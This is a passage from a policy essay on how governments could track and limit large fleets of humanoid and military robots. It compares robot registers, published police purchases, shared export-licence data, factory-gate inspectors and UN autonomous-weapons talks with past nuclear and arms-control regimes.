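Their main finding is that few if any comprehensive restrictions avoid economic costs, because the abilities that make a robot dangerous also make it useful. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, is limited in both the harm it could do if hijacked and the work it can do. They therefore prefer rules that depend on where a robot works, such as a ban in military command centres. They doubt that inspectors could audit enough robots to enforce a ban once millions are in use. They want the United States to set up new oversight institutions now, similar to its aviation regulators, while designs are still cheap to change.

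The paper leaves out robots that an enemy state builds and uses in war, so it does not address a state arming against its neighbours. Its proposals are better suited to hijacked fleets and, to some extent, to a private builder whose robots work in civilian factories.

A register would cost the economy less than RAND's restrictions because it wouldn't limit what a robot can do. If only owners of more than 100 robots had to register, nearly all laboratories and households would be exempt. Restrictions on sales are a heavier burden. *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes analysts who warn that the American ban on new foreign robots could slow research in the United States.

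Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with checking such records. Under agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), operators of nuclear plants account for all their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors test the accounts with measurements. The same sum would work for a robot fleet:

missing robots = opening stock + received − passed on − scrapped − closing stock

If a company starts the year with 1,000 robots, receives 600, sells 200 and scraps 50, it should have 1,350 left. If an inspector counts only 1,150, then 200 are missing. Robots are easier to account for than plutonium, because an inspector can count them exactly, while some plutonium always sticks to pipes and filters. But the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has an easier job in other ways. Only some 1,300 facilities and other sites worldwide are under its safeguards, and it can detect tiny traces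 of nuclear material on a cloth wiped over surfaces. It also has an agreed threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, while there is no agreed number of robots that would be enough for a coup.

Nuclear accounting also has a mixed record. In 1992, IAEA samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it declared. But before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq passed inspections at its declared sites while running a secret uranium enrichment programme at others. A robot register would have the same weakness, because a dishonest owner could keep accurate records of one fleet and leave out another.

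The most serious objection is that governments could abuse the register. A repressive ruler could use it to see which companies, and perhaps which opposition groups, own robots that might be used to resist. RAND's beacon would also show where the robots are, and Russian forces reportedly used a similar signal from DJI's drones to find Ukrainian pilots. A safer register would record only the size of each fleet, not its location, and would require a court order to identify the owner. Those safeguards depend on independent courts, so in a country without such courts the register would probably do more harm than good.

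### Published purchases by armies and police

Since 2022, California police forces have needed their city council or other governing body to approve a policy before they acquire military equipment, which by law includes remotely controlled ground vehicles. They must also report every year how many of each type they hold. In November 2022, San Francisco's elected supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but reversed the vote the next month after protests. The Los Angeles council debated a donated robot dog for months before accepting it in 2023.

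This may be the most useful of the six measures when a government arms itself against its own people. It concerns who the buyer is, and journalists, judges and opposition politicians can read the reports. It costs little, but councils spend time on the debates and criminals learn something about police equipment.

National armies disclose less. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, found that even basic facts about the Pentagon's AI systems are often hidden from Congress and the public. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, about 1.3 per cent of its $1 trillion budget. That figure includes remotely operated drones and weapons, and it doesn't show how many machines the money would buy or which units would receive them.

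Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests putting new rules into America's annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. The only rule specific to autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive, which the department could withdraw at any time. The paper's proposals include a limit on how much autonomous force one person may command, a requirement that several people authorise its use, logs of government AI use that auditors can read, and better protection for officials who report abuses to Congress.

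Purchase data can't reveal whether one person holds the key that approves every robot's software. To reduce the danger of such control, a law could require two institutions, such as the army and a court, to sign any update that changes whom the robots obey. Commanders would object that this is too slow in a war. Forethought accepts that some rules would slow adoption, and prefers safeguards that reduce military strength only slightly. The two-signature rule could apply only to robots stationed at home, where delays matter less.

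Reports can help expose a buildup even if the government lies in them and a legislature controlled by its own party asks no questions, because other people can compare the reports with what they see. Suppose a ministry declares 50 robots and an army officer knows of a depot with 500. The depot alone could be an ordinary stockpile, but the false declaration is evidence that the ministry is hiding robots. The officer can take that evidence to a journalist or a judge.

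The UN Register of Conventional Arms applied this idea between countries. The General Assembly created it in 1991, after Iraq had built up a large army with imported weapons and invaded Kuwait. Each government is asked to list its yearly exports and imports of seven types of heavy weapon, such as tanks, warships and combat aircraft. The exporter and the importer both report the same sale, so a discrepancy can reveal a false or missing entry.

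Reporting to the UN Register of Conventional Arms is voluntary. More than 120 governments reported in the peak years, around 2001, but far fewer have done so recently. China stopped for about a decade because the United States had listed sales to Taiwan. Governments may also report what they buy from their own industry, but this is optional background information, although for robots it would be the most important part. The register's seven categories of weapons don't include robot dogs or humanoids. Adding a category for them would need broad support among UN members, and it would still miss the police forces and companies that hold most of the robots suitable for use within a country's own borders.

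### Licence data shared among allies

When a buyer orders 400 robots from each of five countries, each licensing ministry sees only a modest order. If the ministries pooled their licence applications, they would see that the buyer had ordered 2,000 in total. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement already notify each other of some refused licences, so that a buyer turned away in one country can't easily succeed in another. Pooling applications would also help ministries detect split orders for parts, especially gears and screws from Japan and Germany.

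A shared database would be cheap to run, but most robots need no licence and so would not appear in it. Governments would first have to add robots and joints to their control lists or agree to share customs declarations instead. Some countries' laws also protect the information in exporters' licence applications, and companies would object if a foreign ministry could see who their customers are. An ally might also withhold records about its own police or about a buyer it wants to keep.

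China is the largest gap, because its records would be the most valuable but its relations with the United States are poor. Scripps News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Beijing accused Washington of protectionism over the import ban. Each government would also suspect the other of using shared data to identify its rival's customers. Since neither wants armed groups to collect robots, a narrow exchange might still be possible, in which each warns the other about particular buyers without opening its records.

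Small exchanges of this kind are examples of what diplomats call confidence-building measures, which aim to prevent wars that start from misunderstandings. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), a report of a workshop on AI models, notes that such measures are often voluntary, quicker to agree on than treaties and easier to change. It also warns that governments are often reluctant to join agreements that require them to reveal much about their own capabilities.

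### Inspectors at the factory gate

Rivals have accepted foreign inspectors at their arms factories before. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled one of these missiles, the SS-20, and still made the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a very similar first stage. Up to 30 American inspectors therefore watched the plant's gate around the clock for 13 years, until 2001, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors watched a rocket-motor plant in Utah. At Votkinsk the Americans measured vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile and could open up to eight missile canisters a year.

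The system survived disputes, including one in 1990 over an X-ray machine at the gate, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. A different organisation in Yekaterinburg had developed it, so inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen it even if they had stayed.

Gate monitoring suited missiles because there were few plants and each missile filled a railway car. Humanoids leave the factory in crates that fit in a van, and AgiBot alone shipped about 50 a day in the first half of 2026. Unitree works in rented business parks and contracts out much of its machining. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile plant were also looking for a banned missile. Humanoids are lawful to ship, so a robot treaty would have to limit their numbers or at least require each country to declare them.

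Inspectors could instead count robots at the final test, where each one has to stand and walk before it ships. If each of the five largest humanoid makers had 30 permanent inspectors, as at Votkinsk, the 150 inspectors would cost $45 million a year, assuming $300,000 each, including housing and travel. Governments could afford that, but it would cover only the makers everyone already knows about.

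The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe offers a model for monitoring armies. NATO and Warsaw Pact members signed it in 1990, limiting each side to 20,000 tanks and capping armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. Every year each member sent the others a list of its weapons, the units that held them and where those units were, and the others could send inspectors at short notice to check. Countries didn't have to trust each other's data, because an inspection could expose a false entry and embarrass the country that made it. Members destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

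The Soviet Union also found ways around the treaty. Before signing, it moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the area the treaty covered. It then claimed that some army divisions were coastal defence units of the navy and therefore exempt. Russia stopped taking part in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

A yearly list by unit and location would work for military ground robots, which armies assign to units much as they do tanks. It would reveal a good deal about a state arming against its neighbours. General-purpose robots would be much easier to move to an exempt owner. A government could transfer 5,000 of them to the state railway, where they could do useful work until the army wanted them back. A yearly exchange would also be too slow, since one large maker can supply 2,000 robots in about six weeks.

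### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, show how hard it would be to agree on any treaty on robots. Governments have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and the latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention has 128 member countries and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

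Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all of them belong to the convention, that is more than three-quarters of its members. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

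Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft still called on countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the draft only asked countries to "elaborate" an instrument. A group of government experts will report in 2028. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the other accounts agree that the result includes no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a significant achievement.

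Even a strong agreement would not have limited or counted robots, because the talks concern how weapons choose their targets. Such rules would not cover a force of remotely controlled robots, or unarmed robots that block a street. Limits on numbers would probably meet more resistance, since they would require inspectors and affect civilian industry too.

Countries that want binding rules can write their own treaty outside the convention, and Løvold thinks they will now have to. After the convention failed to ban anti-personnel mines, a group of governments agreed to a separate ban in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the ban discouraged many other countries from using mines. If China stayed out of a robot treaty too, the treaty would not bind the country that makes most of the world's humanoids.
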